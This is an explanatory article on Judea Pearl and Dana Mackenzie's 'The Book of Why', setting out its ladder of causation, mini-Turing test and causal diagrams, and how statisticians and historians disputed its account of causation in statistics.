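# Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "The Book of Why": its claims and their reception

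## The book, its ladder of causation and the mini-Turing test

*The Book of Why* is a popular book by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie about how people reason about cause and effect and how machines might do the same. Basic Books published it on 15 May 2018 with the subtitle *The New Science of Cause and Effect*. Pearl and Mackenzie argue that statisticians excluded causal questions from their field for most of the twentieth century, that diagrams of dots and arrows have since made many of those questions answerable, and that no machine will think like a person until it has a similar picture of causes to work from. Readers have disputed each of these claims.

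Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In the 1980s he introduced Bayesian networks, which let computer programs reason with probabilities, and in 2011 he won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He had already written technical books on causation. In *Artificial intelligence pioneer’s new book examines the science of cause and effect* (2018), UCLA's engineering school described *The Book of Why* as his first book for general readers. Mackenzie is a mathematician turned science writer whose earlier books include *The Big Splat*, a history of ideas about the Moon's origin. They wrote the book in Pearl's voice, so "I" always refers to him.

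The ten chapters mix history with method. Chapter 1 sets out the ladder of causation, a ranking of questions, and the rest of the book depends on this ranking. Chapter 2 describes how the founders of statistics turned away from causes and how the geneticist Sewall Wright drew the first causal diagrams. Chapter 3 covers Bayesian networks and Pearl's loss of faith in them as the key to artificial intelligence (AI). Chapter 4 covers randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, and chapter 5 follows the long argument over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Chapter 6 is about paradoxes. Chapters 7 to 9 present methods for predicting the effects of actions, judging what would have happened otherwise, and tracing how a cause produces its effect. Chapter 10 returns to AI.

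The general press liked the book. Jonathan Knee called it "illuminating" in the *New York Times* on 1 June 2018. Some of Mackenzie's friends considered the review a rave, but Mackenzie thought Knee mostly kept to a "just-the-facts tone". The radio programme *Science Friday* named the book one of its best science books of the year. In *Updates on The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl wrote that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Quanta Magazine* and *The Times* of London had mistaken his criticism of current machine learning for a verdict on AI in general, though this had probably helped sales. He considered the half of the book about how causal models get round machine learning's limits more important, and thought Knee's review was closer to his own optimism.

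Pearl and Mackenzie's revised paperback went on sale on 20 October 2026. It has 448 pages, up from 432 in the original, and adds a new preface and a summary of recent advances. The publisher had promised readers the "key to artificial intelligence" in its 2018 description, but rewrote it for the revision to describe "causal analysis taking center stage in AI".

### Data, diagrams and the do-operator

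Pearl and Mackenzie sum up their message as "you are smarter than your data." Suppose records show that patients who took a medicine recovered faster than patients who did not. The medicine may have worked, or the patients who took it may have been the ones who could afford it and would have recovered just as fast without it. The records alone can't show which explanation is right, but a person who knows something about medicine and money can often help work it out.

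Pearl and Mackenzie attribute part of the difficulty to notation. If B is a barometer's reading, P the atmospheric pressure and k a constant, then B = kP is correct, but so is P = B/k, and neither equation shows that the pressure causes the reading. In *Judea Pearl* (2018), an interview in the American Statistical Association's magazine, *Amstat News*, Pearl said that he asks doubters to write in mathematics that the rooster's crow does not cause the sun to rise. They fail, he said, because the language of probability cannot express it.

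Pearl and Mackenzie offer two notations to fill the gap. The first, a causal diagram, records what an investigator already believes. Its dots stand for variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X can directly affect Y, or, in their metaphor, that Y "listens" to X. One can also read the arrow as a prediction that changing X alone in an experiment would change the probability of Y. Leaving the arrow out is also a claim, and often a bolder one, that changing X would make no difference to Y if Y's direct causes were held fixed.

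The do-operator expresses what the investigator wants to find out. If D stands for taking a drug and L for lifespan, P(L | D) is the probability of living L years among patients whom we see take the drug, while P(L | do(D)) is the probability of living L years if we make a typical patient take it. The two can differ greatly. If only the terminally ill choose the drug, those who take it will die early, so P(L | D) will be low for long lifespans even if the drug is harmless. Severity of illness is a confounder here, a common cause of taking the drug and dying early. Deciding who takes the drug regardless of how ill they are removes the confounding. Similarly, seeing the barometer fall raises the probability of a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand does not affect the weather.

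The introduction sketches a "causal inference engine" that would use the two notations. A user supplies assumptions, usually as a diagram, and a question containing a do. The engine first determines whether the question has an answer under those assumptions. If it does, the engine produces an estimand, a formula made of ordinary probabilities that one can estimate from data, and only then uses the data. Sometimes the question has no answer under the assumptions. For example, if the stage of a disease affects both who takes a drug and how long they live, and nobody can measure the stage, Pearl and Mackenzie regard collecting more data as a waste of time. The investigator has to find out more, or assume more and risk being wrong.

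### The ladder of causation

Pearl and Mackenzie ask what a reasoner can answer with a causal model but not without one, instead of asking what causation is. They sort questions into three rungs: seeing, doing and imagining. Their running example is a shop that sells toothpaste and dental floss.

On the bottom rung, association, the shop's marketing director asks how likely a customer who bought toothpaste is to buy floss as well. Answering this takes only data, because the probability, P(floss | toothpaste), is estimated by the share of toothpaste buyers who also bought floss. The prediction doesn't depend on whether toothpaste leads people to buy floss or the other way round. Pearl places most animals on this rung, along with the learning machines of 2018.

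The middle rung is intervention. What will happen to floss sales if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste? Sales from the last time toothpaste cost twice as much may be a poor guide, Pearl and Mackenzie point out, because there may have been a shortage that raised prices at every other shop too, leaving customers nowhere cheaper to go. This time the shop would be raising its price alone. It could run an experiment, as internet companies do all the time, or build a model of its customers that includes market conditions. If the model is good enough, the shop could use it to predict the result from old sales records without changing the price.

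Counterfactuals occupy the top rung. One example is whether a customer who bought toothpaste today would still have bought it at double the price. No experiment can settle this directly, because she has already bought it at the lower price.

This differs from the question about doubling the price because it involves hindsight, which Pearl and Mackenzie explain with a legal case. Joe blocks a fire escape, a fire breaks out and Judy dies. Let X = 1 mean that the escape was blocked and Y = 1 that Judy died. P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) is the probability that she lives if we make sure the exit is clear, a question on the middle rung. A court asks whether she would have lived with the exit clear, given that it was in fact blocked and she did in fact die. That probability is P(Yₓ₌₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1), where the subscript marks the imagined world with the clear exit. Her death suggests that this particular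 fire was strong and might have killed her anyway. According to Pearl and Mackenzie, one can prove that no do-expression captures the court's question.

A similar gap separates the two lower rungs. Philosophers long tried to define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, written as P(Y | X) > P(Y). By that definition ice cream causes crime, since months with high ice-cream sales also have more crime, but hot weather drives both. Pearl and Mackenzie would instead write P(Y | do(X)) > P(Y), a condition that ice cream does not meet. This does not reduce causation to anything simpler, because "do" is already a causal notion. They accept this, noting that geometers never define a point or a line either.

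### The mini-Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a practical test of machine thought, in which a person exchanges typed messages with a computer and tries to tell it from a human being. In Pearl's mini-Turing test, a machine holds an encoded version of a simple story and must correctly answer causal questions about it that a person could answer. The test is "mini" partly because it covers only causal reasoning, leaving out vision, natural language and other parts of human intelligence. It is also "mini" because the people entering the machine may encode the story in any convenient form, so the machine need not have learned it from experience.

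That last concession is large, because whoever encodes the story has already decided what causes what. Pearl and Mackenzie defend working out how to represent causal knowledge before working out how a machine could acquire it, arguing that a robot with no format for storing such knowledge could experiment on its surroundings at will and retain nothing.

Pearl and Mackenzie's main example is a firing squad. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals two soldiers, A and B. Both soldiers always obey the signal and never fire without it, and both are expert shots, so a bullet from either one kills the prisoner. The diagram has five true-or-false variables, with arrows from the court order to the captain, from the captain to each soldier, and from each soldier to the prisoner's death.

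An example of seeing is learning that A fired. He fires only on the captain's signal, so the captain must have signalled, and B must have fired too. We can infer this by ordinary logic, even though A's shot did not cause B's and the diagram has no arrow between them.

Now suppose that A decides to fire without waiting for the captain's signal. In ordinary logic this is a contradiction, because the rules of the story forbid it. Pearl has the computer break one rule and keep the others. It deletes the arrow from the captain to A, sets A to "fired", and reasons as before. The prisoner dies, because the arrow from A to the prisoner is still there. B probably did not fire, because A's shot is no longer evidence of a signal and B still waits for one. Strictly, the diagram implies only that B's chance of firing equals the prior chance of a court order. The conclusion that B probably did not fire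 comes from the story, in which A acts without a command.

A question on the top rung is whether the prisoner, who is now dead, would be alive if A had not fired. The machine first infers from his death that the court gave the order, the captain signalled and both soldiers fired. It then cuts the arrow into A and sets A to "did not fire", leaving the court, the captain and B as they were. B still fires, so the prisoner still dies. If we had asked beforehand what would happen if A refused to shoot, the answer would have been that the prisoner dies only if the court orders the execution. Here the answer is certain because we know from his death that the court gave the order.

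Pearl and Mackenzie then imagine a reporter who has collected records of many executions. In every one, all five variables are true or all five are false. These records can't answer the last two questions, because a squad in which B ignores the captain and fires whenever A does would produce the same records. If A fires on his own initiative, B fires too only if he copies A. If A holds back after an order, the prisoner still dies if B obeys the captain, but lives if B copies A. Even millions more records would not distinguish the two squads without knowledge of whether B follows the captain or A.

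The firing squad example involves no chance, so Pearl and Mackenzie add an invented case about smallpox. Of a million children, 99 percent are vaccinated. One vaccinated child in 100 has a reaction and one reaction in 100 is fatal, so 99 die. Among the 10,000 unvaccinated children, one in 50 catches smallpox and a fifth of those die, so 40 die. The vaccine has killed more children than the disease, and angry parents might want to ban it. But if nobody had been vaccinated, 20,000 children would have caught smallpox and 4,000 would have died, instead of the 139 who died from either the vaccine or the disease.

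An obvious objection to the test is that a machine could cheat by looking up answers in a list its makers had prepared for every possible question, without having a causal model. Pearl and Mackenzie reply that the list would be too long. They count roughly 30 million possible questions for only ten yes-or-no variables, because a question can combine things seen with things done. A simple count gives the same order of magnitude. A question can ask about any one of the ten variables, and each of the other nine can be unmentioned, seen as 0 or 1, or set to 0 or 1. This gives 10 × 5⁹ questions, or about 20 million.

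Thirty million entries would fit on a phone, so the reply depends on how fast the list grows. Each added variable multiplies the number of entries by about five, and with a little over a hundred variables the list would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing argument against lookup lists. Pearl and Mackenzie also offer it as an answer to the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese Room argument of 1980 they identify with the cheating objection, but it is weaker against his argument. Searle imagined a man following a rulebook for manipulating symbols, and he denied that following rules amounts to understanding, however compact the rules are.

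The count does show that a machine passing the test on stories of any size needs a compact store of causal knowledge and a procedure for getting answers from it. A causal diagram provides both. Pearl and Mackenzie knew of no other model that passed, but they were writing before anyone could put the firing-squad story to a language model in plain English.

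## Did statistics neglect causation?

Pearl and Mackenzie argue that statistics went wrong early in its history. In chapter 2, they describe how Francis Galton and Karl Pearson invented correlation in the late nineteenth century and statistics abandoned causation. They say the field then became "a model-blind data-reduction enterprise", a phrase that has annoyed statisticians ever since.

Pearl admits to writing with hindsight and proudly accepts the label "Whig history", historians' term for judging the past by present knowledge and dwelling on the theories that won. In *Telling and Re-telling History*, a passage cut from the book to save space, Pearl and Mackenzie (2019) argued that this is the only way to understand how statisticians came to avoid causes. They called the silence about causes "almost entirely man-made" and held that Galton and Pearson had stumbled on it and then institutionalized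 it. Hindsight helps find old mistakes, but it is a less reliable guide to what people thought they were doing, which their own writings can help check.

### Galton and Pearson

Galton was puzzled that human heights vary about as much in one generation as in the last. In an 1877 lecture, he modelled inheritance with a board of pins. Balls dropped through the pins bounce left or right at random and pile up in a bell-shaped curve. A second set of pins, standing for a second generation, makes the pile wider, but the spread of human heights stays about the same. Galton therefore added sloping chutes that steered the balls back towards the middle, and he took the chutes to represent a real process in heredity.

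By 1889 Galton had realized that no such process was needed. Tall fathers have sons who are, on average, a little shorter than they are, but tall sons also have fathers who are, on average, a little shorter, and a son's height cannot affect his father's. This is regression to the mean, and it appears whenever two similar measurements are imperfectly related. Correlation, Galton's measure of how closely two things vary together, is the same whichever of the two is the cause. Pearl and Mackenzie use a causal diagram to show that the board is flawed because it passes on each generation's luck as well as its genes. If only the genes are passed on, the curve keeps its width without any chutes.

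Pearl and Mackenzie go too far when they write that Galton "came to believe that causality was no longer needed". He rightly gave up a causal explanation of regression, but he explained correlation by causes. In *Correlations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data*, from December 1888, he argued that many causes act on each of two variables, some of them act on both, and the larger this common share, the closer the correlation. He gave the same explanation in a later essay, *The Foundation of Eugenics*. Pearl and Mackenzie quote a similar sentence from 1889 but treat it as a leftover from his earlier thinking, when it looks more like his account of what correlation is.

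Pearson fits the charge much better. He edited the journal *Biometrika* from its early days until his death in 1936, and for at least two decades his London laboratory was the world centre of statistics. He believed that science describes patterns in our observations and nothing behind them. He saw causation as just perfect correlation, and since he thought no two things in the universe were perfectly correlated, he concluded that no phenomena are causal.

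Pearson had trouble keeping to this. By 1899 he had studied 806 male and 340 female skulls from the Paris Catacombs. Within each sex, length and breadth were almost uncorrelated, but in the pooled data the correlation was 0.197, because men's skulls tend to be both longer and broader. He called this kind of correlation "spurious", as opposed to one that reflects an "organic relationship". Pearl and Mackenzie reasonably ask what "organic" could mean here if not causal.

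Their best evidence of Pearson's influence comes from his former assistant George Udny Yule. In 1899 Yule found that districts which gave more relief to paupers in their own homes had more poverty. This was still true among districts with equal proportions of old people. He concluded that the extra poverty was "due to" the relief, but added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, "due to" meant "associated with".

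The philosopher Zili Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, corrects Pearl and Mackenzie's dates. They cite the 1892 edition of Pearson's *The Grammar of Science*, but Dong finds that Pearson proposed replacing causation with correlation only in the third edition, in 1911. By then Pearson had been publishing on correlation for fifteen years, and Dong reads the proposal as an afterthought in defence of a method that was already succeeding. Pearson's doubts about causes were older, as Pearl and Mackenzie note. He had dismissed force as a cause of motion before he read Galton on heredity.

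### Wright and Niles

Sewall Wright, who looked after guinea pigs for the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to know how much of the variation in their coats came from heredity. Correlations alone could not tell him. In a paper of 1920 he drew arrows from causes to effects and gave each arrow a path coefficient, a number for its strength. Two rules connected the drawing to the data. First, if the causes of a trait are independent, the squares of their coefficients add up to 1, so for heredity, environment and development

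h² + e² + d² = 1.

Second, to get the correlation between two variables, one multiplies the coefficients along each path connecting them and adds the products. Two littermates share an environment, for instance, and this path contributes e × e to the correlation between their coats. Each measured correlation gave Wright an equation, and with enough equations he could solve for the unknown coefficients. In randomly bred animals, heredity accounted for 42 percent of the variation and development in the womb for nearly all the rest. In a highly inbred family, heredity accounted for only 3 percent and development for 92 percent.

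A simpler example from 1921 shows what the method added. Guinea pigs that spent an extra day in the womb weighed 5.66 grams more at birth. It would be natural to conclude that they grow by 5.66 grams a day, but pups born later tend to come from smaller litters, and pups in small litters grow faster throughout the pregnancy. Litter size is a confounder. If p is the direct effect of a day in the womb, l′ and l are the effects of litter size on the length of the pregnancy and on the rate of growth, and q is the effect of growth rate on weight, then

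p + (l × l′ × q) = 5.66.

Wright could not measure growth in the womb, so he calculated it from the correlations among litter size, length of pregnancy and birth weight. These three correlations gave him enough equations to find p, the daily growth, which was 3.34 grams. The other 2.32 grams a day came from litter size.

Henry Niles, whose teacher had studied under Pearson, attacked Wright's method in a paper that Pearl and Mackenzie date to 1921. Dong dates it to 1922, with a second paper in 1923. Niles repeated Pearson's view that causation is only perfect correlation, which meant that Wright could not contrast the two. He also calculated impossible values for some path coefficients, but he had left the arrowheads off his diagrams, and Wright's rules do not work without them. He later blamed the draughtsman for the missing arrowheads, but Dong doesn't believe this, because the calculations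 show that Niles had not understood what the arrows were for.

Niles had a better objection, which Pearl and Mackenzie pass over, that every cause has causes of its own, so a complete diagram would have to cover the whole universe. Pearson similarly wrote in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that one could keep adding contributory causes until they involved everything there is. Wright answered only that isolating a small part of the world works well enough in practice. According to Dong, much later work provided the proper justification, which is that a diagram can stop at any set of variables as long as the ones with no arrows into them are effectively independent of each other.

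Hardly anyone outside animal breeding used path analysis until sociologists took it up in the 1960s. Pearl and Mackenzie blame Pearson's influence, Fisher's later hostility to Wright, and scientists' preference for routine calculations over methods that make them state a hypothesis. Dong thinks Pearson explains only part of the delay. Wright also had no rigorous mathematics for his diagrams, and scientists who took physics as their model had little use for partial causes because they expected a cause to determine its effect completely. Dong concludes that the delay was inevitable, which this evidence can't show, and admits that part of the argument is speculative. But it is hard to dispute, against the book, that Wright needed Galton's and Pearson's invention of correlation before he could invent path analysis, since path coefficients are calculated from correlations.

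### Fisher

Pearl and Mackenzie quote Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician from the 1920s to the 1950s, as writing in 1925 that statistics "may be regarded as… the study of methods of the reduction of data". The ellipsis omits the study of populations and the study of variation, which Fisher (1925) also listed as aspects of the subject in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*. Under the second of these, he discussed how to begin studying the causes of variation in anything "from the yield of wheat to the intellect of man".

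Even the reduction of data, as Fisher described it, starts from a model. The statistician chooses a mathematical form for the population the data came from, estimates its unknown constants, and tests whether the form fits. Dong sees this as Fisher's break with Pearson, who wanted to summarize data without assuming anything about what produced them. "Model-blind" is therefore a poor description of Fisher's statistics, unless "model" means a causal model.

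Fisher relied mainly on experiments to study causes, and he gave science the randomized trial. If chance decides which plots of land receive a fertilizer, a difference in harvest too large to be luck must come from the fertilizer. His introduction of this method shows that he was interested in causes. Pearl and Mackenzie discuss randomized trials in chapter 4, as part of a wider treatment of confounding, and make a narrower complaint about them. They write that until recently Fisher's successors could not prove that a trial measures a causal effect, because they had no language for expressing the effect.

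### The statisticians' answers

Kevin Gray, a marketing scientist with more than thirty years in research, published the first detailed reply in June 2018, in a review on the website KDnuggets. He objected that Pearl and Mackenzie repeatedly say what most statisticians would do in some situation, then show that it would be wrong, without evidence that statisticians would do it. He thought a competent statistician would avoid many of these supposed habits. He wrote that statisticians had spent decades designing complex experiments with causes explicitly in mind, and had often warned researchers against inferring causes from correlations, but the researchers ignored them. He agreed, however, that the field would have progressed faster if Wright had received the attention he deserved.

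Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, was blunter in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019). He rejected the book's description of statistics as "model-blind", saying he had used models for thirty years on subjects from politics to toxicology. He also considered the book's thanks to three sociologists for "ushering social science into the age of causation" an insult to everyone who had studied causation before them.

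Gelman also found factual slips. Pearl and Mackenzie reproduce a graph from Galton's 1886 paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature*. It is labeled "mid-parents", meaning the average height of a child's two parents, but they describe this as the father's height in both the caption and the text. In another caption, they contrast a Latin square, an experimental layout in which each treatment appears once in every row and column, with a randomized design, though a Latin square is also randomized within those limits. Neither slip affects the argument, but the first made Gelman wonder whether they had looked at the graph.

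Gelman nonetheless called the book's examples "great", and he agreed with what he took to be its central point, that statistics courses teach students how to get an answer from a set of assumptions but say too little about where the assumptions come from. Gelman, who writes statistics textbooks himself, also conceded that when textbooks do discuss assumptions, they often dwell on the least important ones, such as the distribution of the errors in a regression.

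In the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, Peter Aronow and Fredrik Sävje (2020) called Pearl a giant of the field but his history "selective and narrow". They complained that it follows Pearl's intellectual ancestors up to Pearl himself and mentions opponents only to prove them wrong. They named ten scholars whose central contributions it omits, including the economists Joshua Angrist, David Card, James Heckman and Guido Imbens and the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Angrist, Card and Imbens later shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on natural experiments. The ten also include James Robins, who published a causal model in 1986 that predates Pearl's and is closely related to it, with a notation that includes the do-operator as a special case.

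Aronow and Sävje worried about readers who first meet the subject in this book, and they had some reason to. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong repeats the book's history as fact, describing most of the twentieth century as a time when statisticians and scientists mostly rejected causality as a subject for science.

### Potential outcomes

Much of the work missing from the book uses potential outcomes, the main alternative to causal diagrams. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in a paper on field experiments, published in Polish in 1923. Each unit, such as a plot of land or a patient, has one outcome that would follow treatment, Y(1), and one that would follow no treatment, Y(0). The effect of treatment on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers usually estimate the average effect over a group.

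Suppose that two severely ill patients would recover in 10 days with a drug and 12 without it, and two mildly ill patients in 4 days with it and 6 without. The drug shortens every recovery by two days. If the severely ill patients take it and the others don't, the recovery times are 10 days against 6, and the drug seems to add four days. If the two who take it are chosen at random, a single trial may still mislead, but the average result over all six possible choices is exactly two days saved. For four patients, this proves what Pearl and Mackenzie say Fisher's successors could not prove, and Neyman's notation is enough to state it.

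In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin developed the approach for studies without randomization. Such studies need an assumption that Rubin's successors call conditional ignorability. The assumption is that, among patients who are alike in certain recorded ways, such as the severity of their illness, who gets the drug has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it. Researchers can then find the drug's effect by comparing similar patients, such as severely ill patients who took the drug and severely ill patients who did not.

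Pearl and Mackenzie discuss Rubin's work in chapter 8, and he is not on Aronow and Sävje's list of omissions. The list names the people who turned potential outcomes into a working tradition. Pearl accepts that potential-outcomes notation can express causal questions. In *Can causal inference be done in statistical vocabulary?* (2019), he named it as an example of the new vocabulary that statistics needed.

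In his Amstat News interview, Pearl complained that researchers assume conditional ignorability because it suits their statistical routines, when they should ask whether it is true. He also complained that they give up when it fails, although other assumptions might still lead to an answer. He said a causal diagram would let them inspect the assumption and often test its implications against data.

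In *More on Gelman’s views of causal inference*, Pearl (2019) posed a small problem in which education affects skill and skill alone determines salary, and asked for the effect of education on salary. He challenged Gelman's readers to solve it step by step as researchers without diagrams would, and reported that nobody tried. The problem is easy. Nothing in it affects both education and salary, so comparing average salaries at different levels of education gives the answer. Comparing only people of equal skill would wrongly give zero. Pearl added that his own textbook treats a larger version using both diagrams and potential outcomes. He said that users of potential outcomes could solve the problem but were not in the habit of turning their understanding of a situation into formal assumptions, which, if true, is a fault in their training.

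### Thinking about causes and writing them down

In *A Statistician’s Re-Reaction to The Book of Why* and his earlier reply to Gray, Pearl (2018) accepted that statisticians had long dealt with causes informally and under other names, but objected that they had not done so mathematically. His replies to critics rest on this distinction, which chapter 2 blurs. His evidence was their equations, which used only the language of probability and so could not express a cause. In the Amstat News interview, he said that statisticians between 1832 and 1974 had many ideas about what a causal conclusion requires, but never formally stated a single causal assumption. He said that a language barrier, not "antagonism or disdain", had kept statistics and causality apart.

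This is hard to reconcile with the book, which describes Pearson and his followers as "actively hostile toward causation" and causal vocabulary as "virtually prohibited" for more than half a century. The publisher's description of the 2026 edition still includes the phrase "a virtual prohibition on causal talk". These passages combine two claims, that statisticians ignored causes and that they had no notation for them.

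The first claim is true of Pearson's philosophy and of Niles, and Yule's footnote suggests that it affected how people wrote, but it is false as a description of the profession. Fisher designed experiments to find causes and argued publicly about whether smoking causes cancer. *Statistical science* recounts that in 1965 William Cochran told the Royal Statistical Society it was time to develop ideas for interpreting observational studies to match those for experiments. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill responded with a set of considerations that point towards causality. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, makes the opposite charge, that Galton, Pearson and Fisher used correlations to draw causal conclusions that observational data could not support.

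The second claim holds up much better. Hill stated his considerations in words and stressed that none was necessary or sufficient. Cochran's appeal suggests how little theory there was for observational data as late as 1965. But "no notation" is too strong, because Wright had one by 1920 and Neyman had one for experiments by 1923. Few statisticians used either to analyse observational data before the 1970s. Pearl's end date of 1974 is the year of Rubin's paper, about two decades before Pearl's diagrams reached statisticians.

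It is harder to judge how much this neglect held back progress. Pearl called the effect "devastating". Gray replied that statisticians work closely with specialists in fields such as medicine and economics, and use the causal language of those fields. Pearl's main evidence was Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment can appear to help men and women separately but harm people overall. Gray said that statisticians learn to watch for it. Pearl answered that they could do so without knowing which figures to trust, and that in a 2014 debate in *The American Statistician* no other contributor had offered a way to decide. That supports his point about the theory, but the responses of a handful of specialists cannot establish his earlier claim to Gray that only "a small percentage" of practising statisticians could solve such problems.

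Pearl's exchange with Gelman in January 2019 narrowed the dispute further. Gelman agreed that data analysis alone cannot solve a causal problem and that statistics courses spend much more time on data than on causal assumptions. Pearl insisted that assumptions are useless "hanging in the air" and that researchers must use them to work out what to estimate before turning to the data. They still disagreed about the past. Gelman objected to the claim in the book's publicity that scientists could now tell whether a drug cured an illness, maintaining that they had been answering such questions long before Pearl. Pearl agreed, but said they had done so "by trial and error" and without mathematical analysis.

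## Can causal diagrams settle causal questions?

The best example of the mathematical analysis Pearl has in mind is back-door adjustment, which chapters 4 and 7 of the book explain. It predicts the result of an intervention from records in which nobody intervened. The investigator chooses a set of variables z, looks at how people with the same z fare with and without the treatment, and averages over the whole population:

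P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Only the left side contains a do, so the right side can be calculated from ordinary records. But the formula is correct only for some choices of z, and finding them takes a diagram. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give two requirements. First, z must not include anything that X affects, directly or indirectly. Second, z must block every back-door path, meaning every route between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X.

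Adjusting for a variable on a path usually blocks the path. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path both point into. A collider already blocks the path, and adjusting for it opens the path. Huntington-Klein (2022), in *Pearl before economists*, describes a trial that randomly assigns tutoring to secondary-school pupils and measures its effect on intelligence. If the researchers look only at pupils who got into college, their estimate will be biased. Tutoring and intelligence both help pupils get in, so an untutored pupil who got in was probably bright to begin with.

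The computer scientist Joseph Halpern reviewed the book favourably in 2019 but found it "a little frustrating" that chapter 4 discusses the back-door rule without stating it clearly. Halpern looked the rule up online. The formula appears in chapter 7, several pages after an explanation in words, and he thought most readers would do better with the formula first.

A hypothetical example illustrates the rule's use. Half of 1,000 patients have low blood pressure, and they are much more likely than the others to have taken a certain drug.

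| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 360 of 400 recovered (0.90) | 80 of 100 recovered (0.80) |
| High blood pressure | 50 of 100 recovered (0.50) | 160 of 400 recovered (0.40) |
| All patients | 410 of 500 recovered (0.82) | 240 of 500 recovered (0.48) |

The raw gap in recovery is 0.82 − 0.48 = 0.34. Adjusting for blood pressure gives recovery rates of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 with the drug and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 without it, which reduces the gap to 0.10.

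Suppose doctors measured blood pressure before treatment, and it affected both who took the drug and who recovered. Blood pressure is then a confounder, and if there are no others, the drug's effect is 0.10. Now suppose they measured it after treatment, and the drug lowers it. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a step through which the drug works, and the first part of the condition rules out adjusting for it. If nothing confounds the comparison, the effect is 0.34. The extra 0.24 arises because the drug raises the share of patients with low pressure from 20 to 80 percent, and low pressure raises the chance of recovery by 0.4 (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24).

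The table is the same in both cases, and data from a million more patients would not help the investigator choose between 0.10 and 0.34. The investigator has to know how the drug and blood pressure are related, and can then use the diagram to determine which number is right.

### Fisher, Cornfield and the smoking gene

Aronow and Sävje's main objection is also based on this dependence on the diagram. They argue that the central problem for scientists, especially in the social sciences, is choosing a valid causal model, since researchers often disagree about what causes what. Drawing diagrams may show exactly where these researchers disagree, but not who is right.

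The argument over smoking and lung cancer is a test case. Fisher thought a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, in which case smoking could be harmless. The statistician Jerome Cornfield disagreed. Chapter 5 of the book has a diagram for each position, but Aronow and Sävje point out that the dispute did not come from a misunderstanding, so diagrams would have done little to resolve it.

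Cornfield's sensitivity analysis did more. It asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the data. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k, and that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry it. The smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' risk is then

(1 + p₁(k − 1)) / (1 + p₀(k − 1)).

This ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀, however large k is. In 1959 Cornfield and colleagues considered a relative risk of 9. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, still cites this case. To produce a relative risk of 9, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5 percent of non-smokers and 90 percent of smokers carried it, it would also have to make lung cancer about 19 times as likely.

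Scientists could accept this argument without agreeing on a diagram. A diagram could not have replaced it, because an arrow shows that an effect may exist but not how large it is. Aronow and Sävje note that, as the book acknowledges, Fisher turned out to be right about the gene, but its influence is weak. Researchers still use this kind of reasoning. In *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025) recommend the E-value. This is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to fully account for a result. For a relative risk of 9, the E-value is about 17.5.

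Aronow and Sävje go too far when they write that Pearl's methods would have allowed no progress until someone had identified and measured the genes. The book also describes front-door adjustment, which can estimate an effect despite a hidden confounder. It would apply here if smoking caused cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs and the gene affected tar only through smoking. Researchers could then estimate smoking's effect on tar, estimate tar's effect on cancer among people with the same smoking habits, and combine the two. Fisher could have disputed this diagram too, for example by suggesting that the gene affects how well lungs clear tar. Huntington-Klein found few real applications of the method.

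The enormous rise in lung cancer deaths over half a century also counted against the genetic explanation. It was the chief reason the Royal College of Physicians rejected that explanation in a 1971 report, which Burch (1977) quotes in *The Biology of Cancer*. Burch was not persuaded, because the recorded rates for men and women had risen at about the same time, although women took up cigarettes some 30 years later. *Causation, mediation and explanation* nonetheless calls Fisher's hypothesis "effectively refuted" by the trend. The rise is strong evidence against a purely genetic explanation, but by itself it does not show that cigarettes, rather than something else that changed, were the cause.

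Pearl and Mackenzie answer the general objection by saying that their book is about representing plausible causal knowledge and combining it with data. They call the idea that causal analysis must find causes from scratch "Niles' mistake", and they regard that task, causal discovery, as much harder and "perhaps impossible". Their answer describes their method fairly, but it does not fit their claim that millions died early because "scientists did not have an adequate language or methodology for answering causal questions". Fisher and Cornfield could state their disagreement clearly, but they needed evidence to settle it.

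### Testing and discovering diagrams

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl how to tell whether a causal model is right. Pearl answered, "We can only falsify models but cannot prove they are correct." He added that scientists reach a consensus "by argument", which includes testing a model and trying changes to it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who reviewed the book for the *Boston Review* in September 2019, gives an example of such a test. Suppose that red cars have more accidents each year. One explanation is that people of a certain type both like red cars and drive more, and so have more accidents. If so, the link between colour and accidents should disappear among people who drive the same amount, and if it remains, the diagram representing this explanation is wrong.

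Such tests work only where a diagram leaves out an arrow. Both diagrams for the blood-pressure example connect every pair of variables, so neither implies that any association will disappear, and the data can't rule out either. Even diagrams with missing arrows can be impossible to tell apart. As Wang and colleagues explain, if A affects B and B affects C, then A and C are unrelated among cases with the same B. The same is true if B affects both A and C.

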